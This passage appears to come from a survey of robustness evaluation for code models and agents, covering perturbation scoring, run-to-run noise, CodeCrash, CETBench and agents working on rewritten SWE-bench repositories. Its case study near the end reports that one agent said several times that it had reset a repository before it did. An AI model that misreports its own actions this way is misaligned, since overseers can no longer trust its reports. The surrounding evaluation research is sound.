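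If all issues had been equally hard for these models, their scores for five successes in a row would have been about 0.5% and 10%. The actual scores are much higher because each model solves some issues reliably and others almost never. The table above therefore overstates the effect for a typical system, but the effect is still large enough to be mistaken for serious fragility.

### Greedy decoding and its limits

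ReCode's main experiment uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so its results don't vary by chance between runs. If a model always gives the same answer to the nominal prompt, a different result on a perturbed version must come from the perturbation.

A model can fail on a reworded prompt without having misunderstood it. When two tokens are almost equally probable, any small edit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program follows from that choice. Another harmless edit might have changed it back. Under greedy decoding, a variant can therefore act much like a new random seed, and worst-case scoring counts only the unlucky results.

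Greedy decoding is also hard to guarantee outside a controlled setup. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a temperature of 0 should make the output deterministic. Yet Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent's resolve rate at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten identical runs. They attribute such differences to floating-point precision, parallel computation and how servers batch requests. Across all twelve configurations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

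Their agents take many steps, and runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of tokens, so a small difference had a long time to grow. A model that writes one short function has less room to diverge, but anyone who tests a model through a commercial API should still measure run-to-run variation instead of assuming it is zero.

### How much measured sensitivity is noise

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on this question, mostly for tasks other than code generation. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, perturbed multiple-choice benchmarks as well as HumanEval and a mathematics benchmark. They recorded whether a model answered each item correctly under each perturbation, then split the variance of those results into two parts:

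$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the average result varies between items, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the result varies between versions of the same item. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

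Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes any run-to-run noise, which is why they call it an upper bound. In principle the bound can be very loose, since the imaginary model that succeeds 90% of the time on everything would have almost all its variance in $V_{\text{prompt}}$. The bound should be tighter for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature 0.

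In the same study, a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Without repeated unperturbed runs, we can't tell how often the ranking would have changed by chance.

Part of the measured sensitivity can also come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on 12 prompt templates with greedy decoding. On a multiple-choice science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when the researchers scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose checker recognises equivalent expressions, the ordinary scoring was about as stable as the judge's.

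Unit tests resemble the MATH checker because they accept any program that returns the right results. This artefact should be smaller for code, then, unless the benchmark's software fails to extract a program from a reply that contains other text, or calls a renamed function by its old name.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but their human annotations show that this depends on whether one measures average accuracy or consistency on each question. Annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for only 68% of the questions. The model got the other 16 right under some templates and wrong under others, though its average accuracy hardly changed. A worst-case score would count all 16 as failures, but some of those answers might have changed on a plain rerun because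 GPT-4.1-mini is a hosted model.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in output to repeated sampling from the same model. Judging a prompt by a single answer is therefore risky, but the range doesn't apply to pass rates on code, because creative writing has no unit tests.

### Repeating the nominal prompt

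The most direct control is to run the nominal prompt as many times as there are variants. If a model passes all five nominal runs on 59% of tasks and all five variants on 59% of tasks, the perturbations have had no visible effect, regardless of the Robust Drop.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied this control to 25 language models that judge other models' output. They gave each judge an instruction twice and a reworded version of it twice, then subtracted its rate of agreement with itself on identical wording from its rate across wordings. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, so some of the sensitivity was real, but the reduction reached the size they had declared practically meaningful on only two.

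Their correction has a weakness that also applies to code models. If a judge's verdicts often change when the same input is repeated, a perturbation can't reduce agreement much further, so heavy noise can hide a real effect. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, one wrong decoding setting added enough noise to hide the entire effect. They now draw no conclusions from a judge whose self-agreement on a task is below 0.90.

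Worst-case code scores behave the same way. In each row below, perturbation lowers the success rate on every task by ten points:

| Success rate, nominal → perturbed | Difference in average score | Difference in five-in-a-row score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 80% | 10 points | 26 points (59% → 33%) |
| 50% → 40% | 10 points | 2 points (3% → 1%) |

The five-in-a-row score exaggerates the effect for a strong model and almost hides it for a weaker one. Comparing the average success rate on repeated nominal runs with the average on variants avoids both distortions.

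### Pairs and intervals

Pairing each task's nominal and perturbed results makes a comparison more precise, because the task's difficulty affects both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025, not the Wang of the ReCode paper) quantifies this for comparisons between two models. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, two models with accuracies around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing results by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

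Some of ReCode's smaller drops look weak by this standard. CodeGen-16B-mono solved two fewer HumanEval tasks when one blank line was added after the partial code. Its Robust Relative of 3.66% means that six tasks changed, so it lost four and gained two. By a sign test, six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 69% of the time. Because decoding was greedy, the six changes are real for these tasks, but they are no evidence that a blank line would hurt this model on other tasks of the same kind.

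Back-translation of the docstring is a clearer case. The same model lost 14 tasks and gained four, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. CodeGen-2B-mono lost five and gained two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The test works here because each of these changes has a single version. With several variants per task, ReCode counts a loss if any variant fails and a gain if any succeeds, so chance alone would no longer be expected to produce equal losses and gains.

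To account for random output, *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on rewritten repositories, ran each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. It calculated a confidence interval for the average drop by simulating 20,000 repetitions of the experiment from the observed success rates and taking the middle 95% of the results. The set of tasks stayed fixed, so the interval applies only to those tasks. Generalizing to similar tasks would require resampling the tasks as well.

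If an agent succeeds in all 20 runs of a task, the simulation sets its success rate at 100%, and the task contributes no uncertainty. But an agent with a true success rate of 95% would also succeed in all 20 runs more than a third of the time. For single tasks, Mahmud and colleagues use Newcombe intervals, which account for this and are much wider. Even when an agent solves a task in every nominal run and on every variant, the interval for the difference extends 16 points in each direction. Only a change of roughly 25 points or more can be distinguished from chance, so 20 runs per condition are rarely enough to draw a conclusion about a single task, though they can be enough for a whole benchmark.

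Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Halving the effect quadruples the runs needed, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

### One run on each of many variants

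A benchmark builder with a fixed budget must choose between testing many variants once and testing a few variants repeatedly. Mahmud and colleagues derive the answer for the average score on a task. Let $R$ be the total number of perturbed runs, divided into $K$ runs on each of $R/K$ variants. The variance of the estimated success rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average success rate over all possible variants. The between-variant variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true success rate differs across variants. The within-variant noise $\nu$ reflects the randomness of single runs and is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on a given variant.

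Only the $\sigma^2$ term grows with $K$. Repeating a run on the same variant gives information only about the model's randomness, while a run on a new variant also gives information about the variants. One run per variant is therefore best whenever the variants differ in difficulty.

Suppose a model always solves half of the possible variants of a task and solves the other half 60% of the time. Its average is 80%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and $\nu$ is 0.12. With 20 runs, the standard error (the square root of the variance) depends on the split:

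| Variants × runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 8.9 points |
| 10 × 2 | 10.0 points |
| 4 × 5 | 12.6 points |
| 1 × 20 | 21.4 points |

The formula assumes that the builder draws variants independently and wants the average success rate. It doesn't favour the same design for finding the variants that break a model. A model might solve every variant of one task 80% of the time, while on another task it always fails a fifth of the variants and always solves the rest. One run on each of 20 random variants gives 16 successes on average for both tasks, so the results can't distinguish them. But a user who gets a wrong answer on the first task can try again, while on the second task retrying the same wording won't help.

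Repeated runs distinguish chance failures from fragility. To limit the number of runs, an evaluator can run every variant once, then rerun only the ones that failed. The estimate for a rerun variant should exclude the first failure, because that failure triggered the rerun and counting it would make the variant look worse than it is.

### When to use the average and when the worst case

Average-case scoring suits questions about ordinary use. A programmer normally writes a request in one way and wants to know how likely it is to work. The average success rate over realistic variants estimates that likelihood. It doesn't fall merely because the suite has more variants, and one invalid variant out of 20 can change a task's score by at most five percentage points. Average-case scoring also suits comparisons between models, as long as all of them face the same mix of changes.

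But the average can hide important failures. A model that fails one wording of every task can have the same average as one that fails every wording of a few tasks. Gains on some variants can also cancel losses on others, as they apparently did for GPT-4.1-mini on MATH.

Worst-case scoring makes more sense when one failure is expensive or when someone else controls the wording. A company that sends the same request in thousands of automated prompts with slightly different formatting may need all of them to work. An attacker who can choose the variant will choose one that fails. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues (2024) that worst-case performance across prompts is a more informative lower bound on a model's capability than the average. If the variants are drawn at random, the worst score is a bound only for the variants in the sample.

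A worst-case score also needs more evidence behind it than an average does. The variants must be valid, the score must be reported with the number of variants, and the system must either be deterministic or be compared with repeated runs on the original prompts. If the output is random, it helps to separate variants that fail occasionally from those that fail almost every time, since only the latter suggest a wording that the model can't handle.

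## Testing models that read, compare or revise given code

A model that writes an incorrect program after a perturbation may have misinterpreted the request, continued from the wrong place in the function, or happened to pick a bad token early on. Giving the model a complete program and a fixed question about it removes some of these possible causes.

In output prediction, the model gets a function and a call and must state what the call returns. In input prediction, it gets a result instead of a call and must find an input that produces it. In equivalence checking, it gets two programs and must decide whether they behave the same. In code revision, unlike in the other three tasks, the model writes code, but it starts from a finished method and a reviewer's comment that asks for a specific change.

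Prediction questions usually come from *CRUXEval*, by Gu, Rozière and colleagues, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. Running the function gives the right answer, so the evaluator needs no test suite. Rewrites are also easier to validate here than in code generation, because they only have to return the same value for the one input in the question, which a single run can check.

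### CodeCrash

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) perturbed 1,279 such questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, which draws on 85 solutions submitted to the programming site LeetCode. They first removed comments and standardised the formatting, then applied one kind of change and ran each variant on its input.

The structural changes rename everything to placeholders, rewrite conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form, or insert garbage code such as branches that never run and functions that nothing calls. A fourth setting combines all three. The other changes add false text, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand. This made-up example shows all three kinds of false text at once, although CodeCrash tests them separately:

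```python
def f(s):                # returns "cab"            (hint)
    t = ""
    for c in s:          # this loop never runs     (comment)
        print("The letters keep their order")     # (print statement)
        t = c + t
    return t

assert f("abc") == ??
```

The function reverses the string, so the answer is `"cba"`. The comment and the print statement plainly misdescribe the surrounding code. The hint is more deceptive because it has the right type and looks like a possible result.

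Across 17 models, output-prediction scores fell by an average of 23.2% when the models answered directly and 13.8% when they reasoned step by step first. An earlier version of the paper (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *CODECRASH*) reported falls of over 14 percentage points for the combined structural changes and over 11 for each kind of false text. These falls are consistent with the 23.2% figure, since they average 13 points across those four settings, or about 23% of the models' unperturbed score of about 57%.

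The earlier version breaks the falls down by dataset, for direct answers:

| Change | Points lost, CRUXEval | Points lost, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rename everything | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Reformat conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Insert garbage code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

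Renaming lowers scores more on LiveCodeBench because its functions have meaningful names, whereas every CRUXEval function is already called `f`. In these tasks the code alone determines the answer, so a drop after renaming shows that the model had been relying on the name. Code generation benchmarks show this less clearly, because removing the name may also remove part of the request.

Combining structural changes makes the weakness worse, as Lam and colleagues write, but the changes hardly seem to compound. On CRUXEval, the combined fall is 13.2 points, only slightly larger than the 11.8-point sum of the three separate falls.

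*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader evaluation by some of the same researchers, covers 26 models. It applied the combined structural change and the three kinds of false text to newer models, using new problems from GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank with function names masked from the start. Scores fell by 14.1% on average.

That is less than CodeCrash's 23.2%, but the questions, prompts and models all differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether models have improved. The average also combines models with very different unperturbed scores. GPT-5 and o4-mini scored about 98% on unperturbed code-reasoning questions, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 58%.

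### Does a false comment preserve the task?

Python ignores comments, so a false one doesn't change what the function does. CRUXEval's original prompt, reprinted in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), tells the model to give the output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". The correct answer is therefore what the code returns, and a model that answers `"cab"` is wrong.

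The same comment could change the right answer in another task. If the task were to repair the function above, a programmer who read that the letters keep their order might reasonably conclude that the loop has a bug. False comments therefore preserve semantics for output prediction but not for repair or completion, where comments are evidence of what the code should do.

The print statements, however, add printed output without changing the return value, so they don't preserve behaviour under the strict definition of equivalence.

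Both kinds of variant add false information, so they test whether a model relies on the code or the text when the two conflict. Models differ widely in this, and a single robustness score would hide the difference. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 to comments and 13 to hints.

Trusting text is sometimes reasonable. Lam and colleagues allowed at most 200 tokens for direct answers, which leaves little room to trace a loop. Under that limit, a model may well do better on ordinary code by believing the comments. A model that ignored all comments would be perfectly robust to these changes but probably less useful in a real project. Adding true comments of the same length would be a good control, because it would separate the effect of false information from the effect of extra text.

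Step-by-step reasoning lets a model check a comment against the code, but it doesn't always help. In their slides, Lam and colleagues describe a case in which QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, reached the correct answer, −1, before its reasoning turned to a comment giving 12. After failed attempts to justify 12 and reconcile it with −1, its output degenerated. The earlier paper reports over 12,000 redundant tokens from QwQ-32B under false hints. Such collapses are extreme, but plausible hints also made reasoning models use two to three times as many tokens, an increase that accuracy scores don't measure.

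### Changing the input as well as the code

Spiess and colleagues left the CRUXEval functions unchanged and mutated each input according to its type. They ran the function to get the new answer, and kept ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. Besides average accuracy, they report the share of programs for which a model predicts all ten outputs correctly. This second measure works like Robust Pass, but with varied inputs instead of varied prompts.

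A changed input has its own correct answer, so it isn't a semantics-preserving variant, and it may be harder to work through. But the 11 open-weight models in the study lost only 1.1 points on average, so these inputs seem about as hard as the originals.

In a separate test, Spiess and colleagues kept the inputs and changed the code. They used four transformations from NatGen, including dead code and the `for`/`while` switch, and separately replaced the variable names with common but unrelated ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the 14 models:

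| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2 | 43.3 | 4.4 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

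(The last two columns cover all of CRUXEval, on which the models' original scores are up to two points higher.)

The two 7-billion-parameter models have nearly the same accuracy on new inputs, but Qwen gets all ten right for almost four times as many programs. Its successes are concentrated in programs that it can follow, while Nemotron's are scattered, perhaps partly because of randomness in its output. A generation benchmark can't reveal this difference because the computer, rather than the model, runs the generated program on the test inputs.

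GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, has by far the largest falls. Spiess and colleagues describe it as brittle and suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be more robust because compression has a regularising effect. Another of their experiments points to a different explanation. When they added instructions to track types and exceptions to the prompt, without changing the programs or inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original questions fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. Its accuracy on the new inputs was 76.0%, leaving a gap of only 0.2 percentage points.

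GPT-5.2 therefore scores between 75% and 80% in every condition except the original one, so the 99% needs explaining. The model may have memorised the benchmark in its published form, or something may have differed in that run. Spiess and colleagues also used default API settings, which may not give every model the same amount of reasoning. Whatever the cause, the 20-point drop is weak evidence that unfamiliar inputs are harder for GPT-5.2.

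The prompt mattered even more for inputs that make a program crash. Spiess and colleagues collected over 800 of these. The original prompt required a literal value, which a crashing program doesn't return, and had no instructions about exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception for only 15% of the inputs. Adding an instruction and an example of an exception raised its score to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 98%.

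Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, such as loop checks and `if` conditions. Pooled over all models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27, although Gemini 3 Pro didn't follow this pattern. A rewrite can add decisions without changing the result, for example by inserting an `if` that is always false. Part of a drop in output-prediction accuracy may therefore come from the extra steps to trace rather than from the code's new form.

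### Telling harmless edits from harmful ones

A suite with only behaviour-preserving edits can't test whether a model notices edits that change behaviour. CETBench, which Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, contains both. Models must judge whether two Python programs are equivalent, and each of the benchmark's seven kinds of edit has a preserving and a breaking form. For example, negating an `if` condition and swapping its two branches preserves behaviour, while negating the condition alone breaks it. The preserving form of variable renaming changes the name everywhere, while the breaking form changes it only in some places.

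The programs are solutions to programming-contest problems, which come with test cases. Oza and colleagues kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed every test, and a breaking edit only if the edited program failed at least one test while the other program in the pair passed them all. As with differential testing in general, only the second check is conclusive, because a program can pass every test and still behave differently on other inputs.

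Some pairs start as two copies of the same program, which then receive one to five edits in total. Before the edits, every model called at least 99% of these pairs equivalent. Afterwards, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | Preserving edits (%) | Breaking edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 81.0 |
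| GPT-5-nano | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5 | 93.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder labels almost any two programs that look alike as "equivalent", so it would be the most robust model in the table if only behavior-preserving edits were counted. Generation benchmarks have no counterpart to the right-hand column because they rarely include variants that should change the answer.

The paper's title describes the small models better than the large ones. Over the whole benchmark, with equal weight on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 84.9% before the edits to 85.7% after, and GPT-5.1's from 84.7% to 83.9%. GPT-4o's score was helped by edits that rename a variable in only some places, which are easy to spot because they often leave an undefined name. On a separate test set without renaming, GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the breaking edits to identical programs.

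Other pairs start as two different correct solutions to the same problem. GPT-5.1 classified only about half of these as equivalent before any edit. The benchmark's definition of equivalence may be at fault. Oza and colleagues define programs as equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and leave the problem statement out of the prompt. Contest solutions only need to agree on the inputs that the problem allows. If a problem allows only positive numbers, two correct solutions can give different outputs for zero, and "not equivalent" is then the right answer under the stated definition.

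The same tendency inflates a later score. After edits that introduced errors into these pairs, GPT-5.1 correctly answered "not equivalent" 92.6% of the time, but it had already given that answer for half of the pairs before the edits. Oza and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that in many correct rejections, the models blamed the difference in algorithm and overlooked the actual error.

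Fine-tuning Mistral on a mix of original and edited pairs raised its score on breaking edits to identical programs from 0.2% to 77.0%, but lowered its score on preserving edits from 98.0% to 87.5%. As with ReCode's dead code, the model learned much of the missing skill from examples generated by the benchmark's own program.

### Revising code after review

Pirouzkhah and colleagues, whose nine Java rewrites are examined in the section on rewriting code, tested five revision tools on 2,032 methods from GitHub. Each method comes with a reviewer's comment and the change the developers made. The tools ranged from T5-small, fine-tuned for the task, to DeepSeek-V3. If a rewrite renamed a variable, the researchers also changed the name in the comment so that it still matched the code.

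Their main measure is exact match with the human revision. That revision was written for the original method, so they applied the same rewrite to the revision before comparing. If a rewrite wraps the method in a `try`/`catch` block, the expected answer has the block too. They tested each tool only on methods it had revised correctly before the rewrite, so every tool starts at 100%. The largest fall was 45.3%, for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

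Exact match makes these falls look worse than they are. A second measure, edit match, asks only whether the tool made all the required changes, even if it also made others. These are the falls for two of the rewrites on methods that all five tools had originally revised correctly:

| Tool and rewrite | Fall in exact match | Fall in edit match |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, `if` and `else` branches swapped | 45.2% | 14.0% |
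| T5-small, result stored in a variable before `return` | 33.3% | 4.0% |

In most of its additional failures on the second rewrite, T5 made the change the reviewer asked for but also changed something else. It may have removed the needless variable, which many reviewers would welcome. Pirouzkhah and colleagues treat undoing a rewrite as a sign of memorised patterns, but it could equally be ordinary tidying. Harmless extra edits usually pass unit tests, so a generation benchmark wouldn't detect them. They matter in code review because someone has to read every changed line.

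How the researchers selected methods may also add to the drops. A method qualified if at least one of ten generated revisions was an exact match. Suppose a tool gets a particular method right on 10% of its attempts. That method has a 65% chance of qualifying, but a second set of ten attempts on the unchanged method would still fail 35% of the time. The researchers report no such rerun, so the drops combine the effect of the rewrites with chance.

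After adjusting for tool and kind of rewrite, the odds of an exact match also rose with the rewrite's distance from the lines under review. They were about half as high for rewrites inside those lines as for rewrites before them. However, only 137 of about 10,400 rewrites were inside the lines, and location and the other measured features together explained only 6% of the variation in outcomes. Repeating the lines under review in the comment, or inserting the comment into the code, usually made the tools less consistent.

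## Testing coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent starts with a whole repository and has to find the relevant code itself, whereas the code-review tools in the last section received the exact method to revise. The agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns their results and calls the model repeatedly until it finishes.

Most tests of coding agents use SWE-bench or one of its successors. Each task contains a GitHub issue describing a bug or a requested feature, and the repository as it stood before its developers made the change. The agent edits the files and submits a patch. *UTBoost* (2025) describes the two kinds of tests that determine the result. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and should keep passing. SWE-bench Verified consists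 of 500 Python issues that passed a screening by 93 developers for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder tasks from larger projects.

These tests also accept some wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the resolve rate of Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. This drop is more than twice the largest one in the main perturbation study below.

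ReCode takes one answer for each variant of a problem and scores the worst, which works poorly for agents. An agent takes dozens of steps, so a rewrite can mislead it before it has written any code, for example by sending a search to the wrong file. The agent can also use version control to undo the perturbation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results vary between identical runs, so one failure on a rewritten repository is very weak evidence that the rewrite caused it.

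### Fourteen transformations for a whole repository

Mahmud and colleagues designed *A Jagged Frontier* around these problems. (Some indexes list it as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, the title under which its strict definition of equivalence appears earlier.) Their catalogue has nine rewrites of existing code and five insertions:

- The rewrites swap `if` and `else` branches, split an `and` condition into nested `if` statements, turn comparisons around, reorder operands in sums and products, add double negations, rewrite `for` loops, unroll one pass of a `while` loop, rename local variables and split strings in two.
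- The insertions wrap a block in a condition that is always true or in a `try`/`except` that changes nothing, or they add an unreachable block, a variable that nothing reads or a method whose body never runs.

Rules that work on a short function can fail in a repository. For example, `a + b` can become `b + a` for numbers but not for strings, so the software infers the operands' types and skips the sum if it can't. An extra method is harmless in most classes, but some frameworks restrict what a class may contain, so the software doesn't add methods to those classes. It rewrites loops using the safe but unnatural `next()` translation described earlier.

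This caution makes some of the changes very small. The renaming rule skips parameters and any variable that the code passes as an argument, indexes, sets from a function call or assigns more than once. Few variables in ordinary Python remain eligible, so the study provides little evidence of how agents cope with unfamiliar names. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Silin Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested memorisation, made much larger changes. Its agents worked through a translator that renamed a project's own files, classes and functions. Renaming alone lowered resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and combining it with other changes lowered them by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

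To check their rules, Mahmud and colleagues applied each transformation by itself at every eligible place in three projects, then ran the projects' tests. SymPy, a mathematics library, had 12,994 tests; sqlfluff, which checks SQL code, had 10,060; and xarray, which handles labelled arrays, had 19,917. None of the 14 transformations changed any test's result.

This is far more than Wang and colleagues report for ReCode, but it leaves gaps. The comparison rule, as the appendix words it, may still allow the unsafe swap of two `s.pop()` calls described earlier, and the three test suites may never run such a line. The experiment also used other projects, such as Ansible and the web browser qutebrowser. Mahmud and colleagues didn't rerun the tests on each variant, reasoning that a sequence of harmless changes is itself harmless. This holds only if every rule is safe everywhere, which three test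 suites can't establish.

Testing each variant takes few resources compared with running an agent on it. When Chen and colleagues reordered or rewrote code, they kept a repository only if the PASS_TO_PASS tests still passed and the FAIL_TO_PASS tests still failed. The second condition shows that the rewrite hasn't accidentally fixed the bug.

Even thousands of tests can miss a difference between a rewritten repository and the original. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to move 20 repositories to another language, framework, platform or build system. In 88 submissions, the agent had actually done the migration and the result passed every fixed check, with an average of about 6,500 checks per task. Six other agents then spent up to an hour each looking for differences from the original, and found them in 60 of the 88. Swapping two branches is much safer than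 replacing a programming language, so that rate doesn't carry over to perturbation suites. But the same kind of search would be a stronger check on a transformation than the project's own tests.

### The experiment

For each variant, a program picks three of the 14 transformations at random and, for each of these, a random share of the source files. It always includes the files that the reference patch edits, and it changes 70% of the eligible places in each selected file. It leaves test files unchanged. The median variant changes about 7% of the source lines.

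Mahmud and colleagues used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing and can pass work to subagents. They ran each model and scaffold pair on every issue 40 times, with 20 nominal and 20 perturbed runs as described in the section on scoring, for a total of 17,280 runs.

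Opus 4.5 had solved all 54 issues before the experiment. Selecting them this way doesn't inflate the drops, because the 20 nominal runs were new, though selection may have inflated the drops for the code-review tools. It does exclude harder issues, which agents solve only some of the time and which a small disturbance might affect more.

### Small falls and higher costs

| Benchmark and scaffold | Resolved, original repositories | Average fall, four models | Largest fall, one model |
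|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 points | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 points | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points | 6.7 (Opus) |
| Pro, OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points | 4.2 (Kimi) |

Rewriting the repositories lowered the resolve rate slightly, by an average of 2.2 points across 16 configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark). The rate fell in 13 of them, and six of those falls were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would typically produce about one significant result.

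Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent on Verified but 5.5 in OpenCode on the same issues. Mahmud and colleagues call this pattern jagged and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase. Some of this variation is probably noise, since ten of the 16 intervals include zero.

They also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust. On average, its score drops 0.5 points less on Verified and 1.8 points less on Pro, but the standard errors of these differences, roughly estimated from the number of runs, are up to 1.5 and 1.9 points. Another set of runs could easily reverse the first difference and perhaps the second.

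Three issues account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point fall for Opus. On one of them, its resolve rate dropped by 50 points. On the other 23 issues, it dropped by between two and three points on average. Mahmud and colleagues infer that brittleness depends on the particular combination of issue, model and scaffold, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 14 of the 432 combinations (about 3%) have a 95% interval that excludes zero, which is no more than chance could produce. The largest change they report is a 55-point improvement in resolve rate after the rewriting, by MiniMax in OpenCode on an issue from the plotting library seaborn.

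Cost rose more consistently. Among runs that resolved the issue, it rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight configurations on Verified. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. The number of steps on Verified rose by at most 9.9%, so much of the 22.9% increase came from using more tokens per step. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were confused, because inserted code makes files longer and therefore more expensive to read. Testing variants padded with harmless comments of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from reading longer files.

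On Verified, Opus in mini-SWE-agent took fewer steps on the rewritten versions of every issue, 19.8% fewer on average, and wrote about twice as much per step. On Pro, it took only 1.3% fewer steps. Mahmud and colleagues describe this as Opus compressing its work. But the drop is oddly uniform on Verified and nearly absent on Pro, so it might also come from an unnoticed difference between the nominal and perturbed runs, such as a change in how the provider served the model.

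### How agents reacted to the rewritten code

To see what went wrong, Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs. They chose most of them for unusual results, such as a large fall or a jump in cost, and the rest because the perturbation seemed likely to have interfered. The cases therefore show what can happen but not how often it does.

In one run on Openlibrary, an online library catalogue, Opus searched the code for a keyword from the issue and was misled by several unread variables that the perturbation had added with the same keyword. In a run on the testing tool pytest, a unit test failed on code containing a string that the perturbation had split in two. Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to the split string, ruled out its own edit as the cause and submitted an incorrect patch.

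Other agents tried to remove the strange code. Opus simplified some of the always-true conditions in qutebrowser as part of its patch, which added changes that could go wrong. MiniMax, working on the same project, found in the commit history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reverted that commit before making its final changes. Qwen decided to reset the plotting library Matplotlib, and said several times that it had done so before it did. Yet in a run on the Requests library, Opus repeatedly read rewritten code and never commented on it.

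When an agent reverts the perturbation, it is working on the original repository again, so the run pulls the measured drop in performance towards zero. Mahmud and colleagues had seen this in earlier trials, where agents often reset repositories that contained too many planted strings and methods. They therefore limited each of these two transformations to five keywords per variant and ten files per keyword, apart from the files in the reference patch, which they always changed. These limits make agents less likely to detect the perturbation, but they also mean that the team set its strength according to what agents would leave in place.

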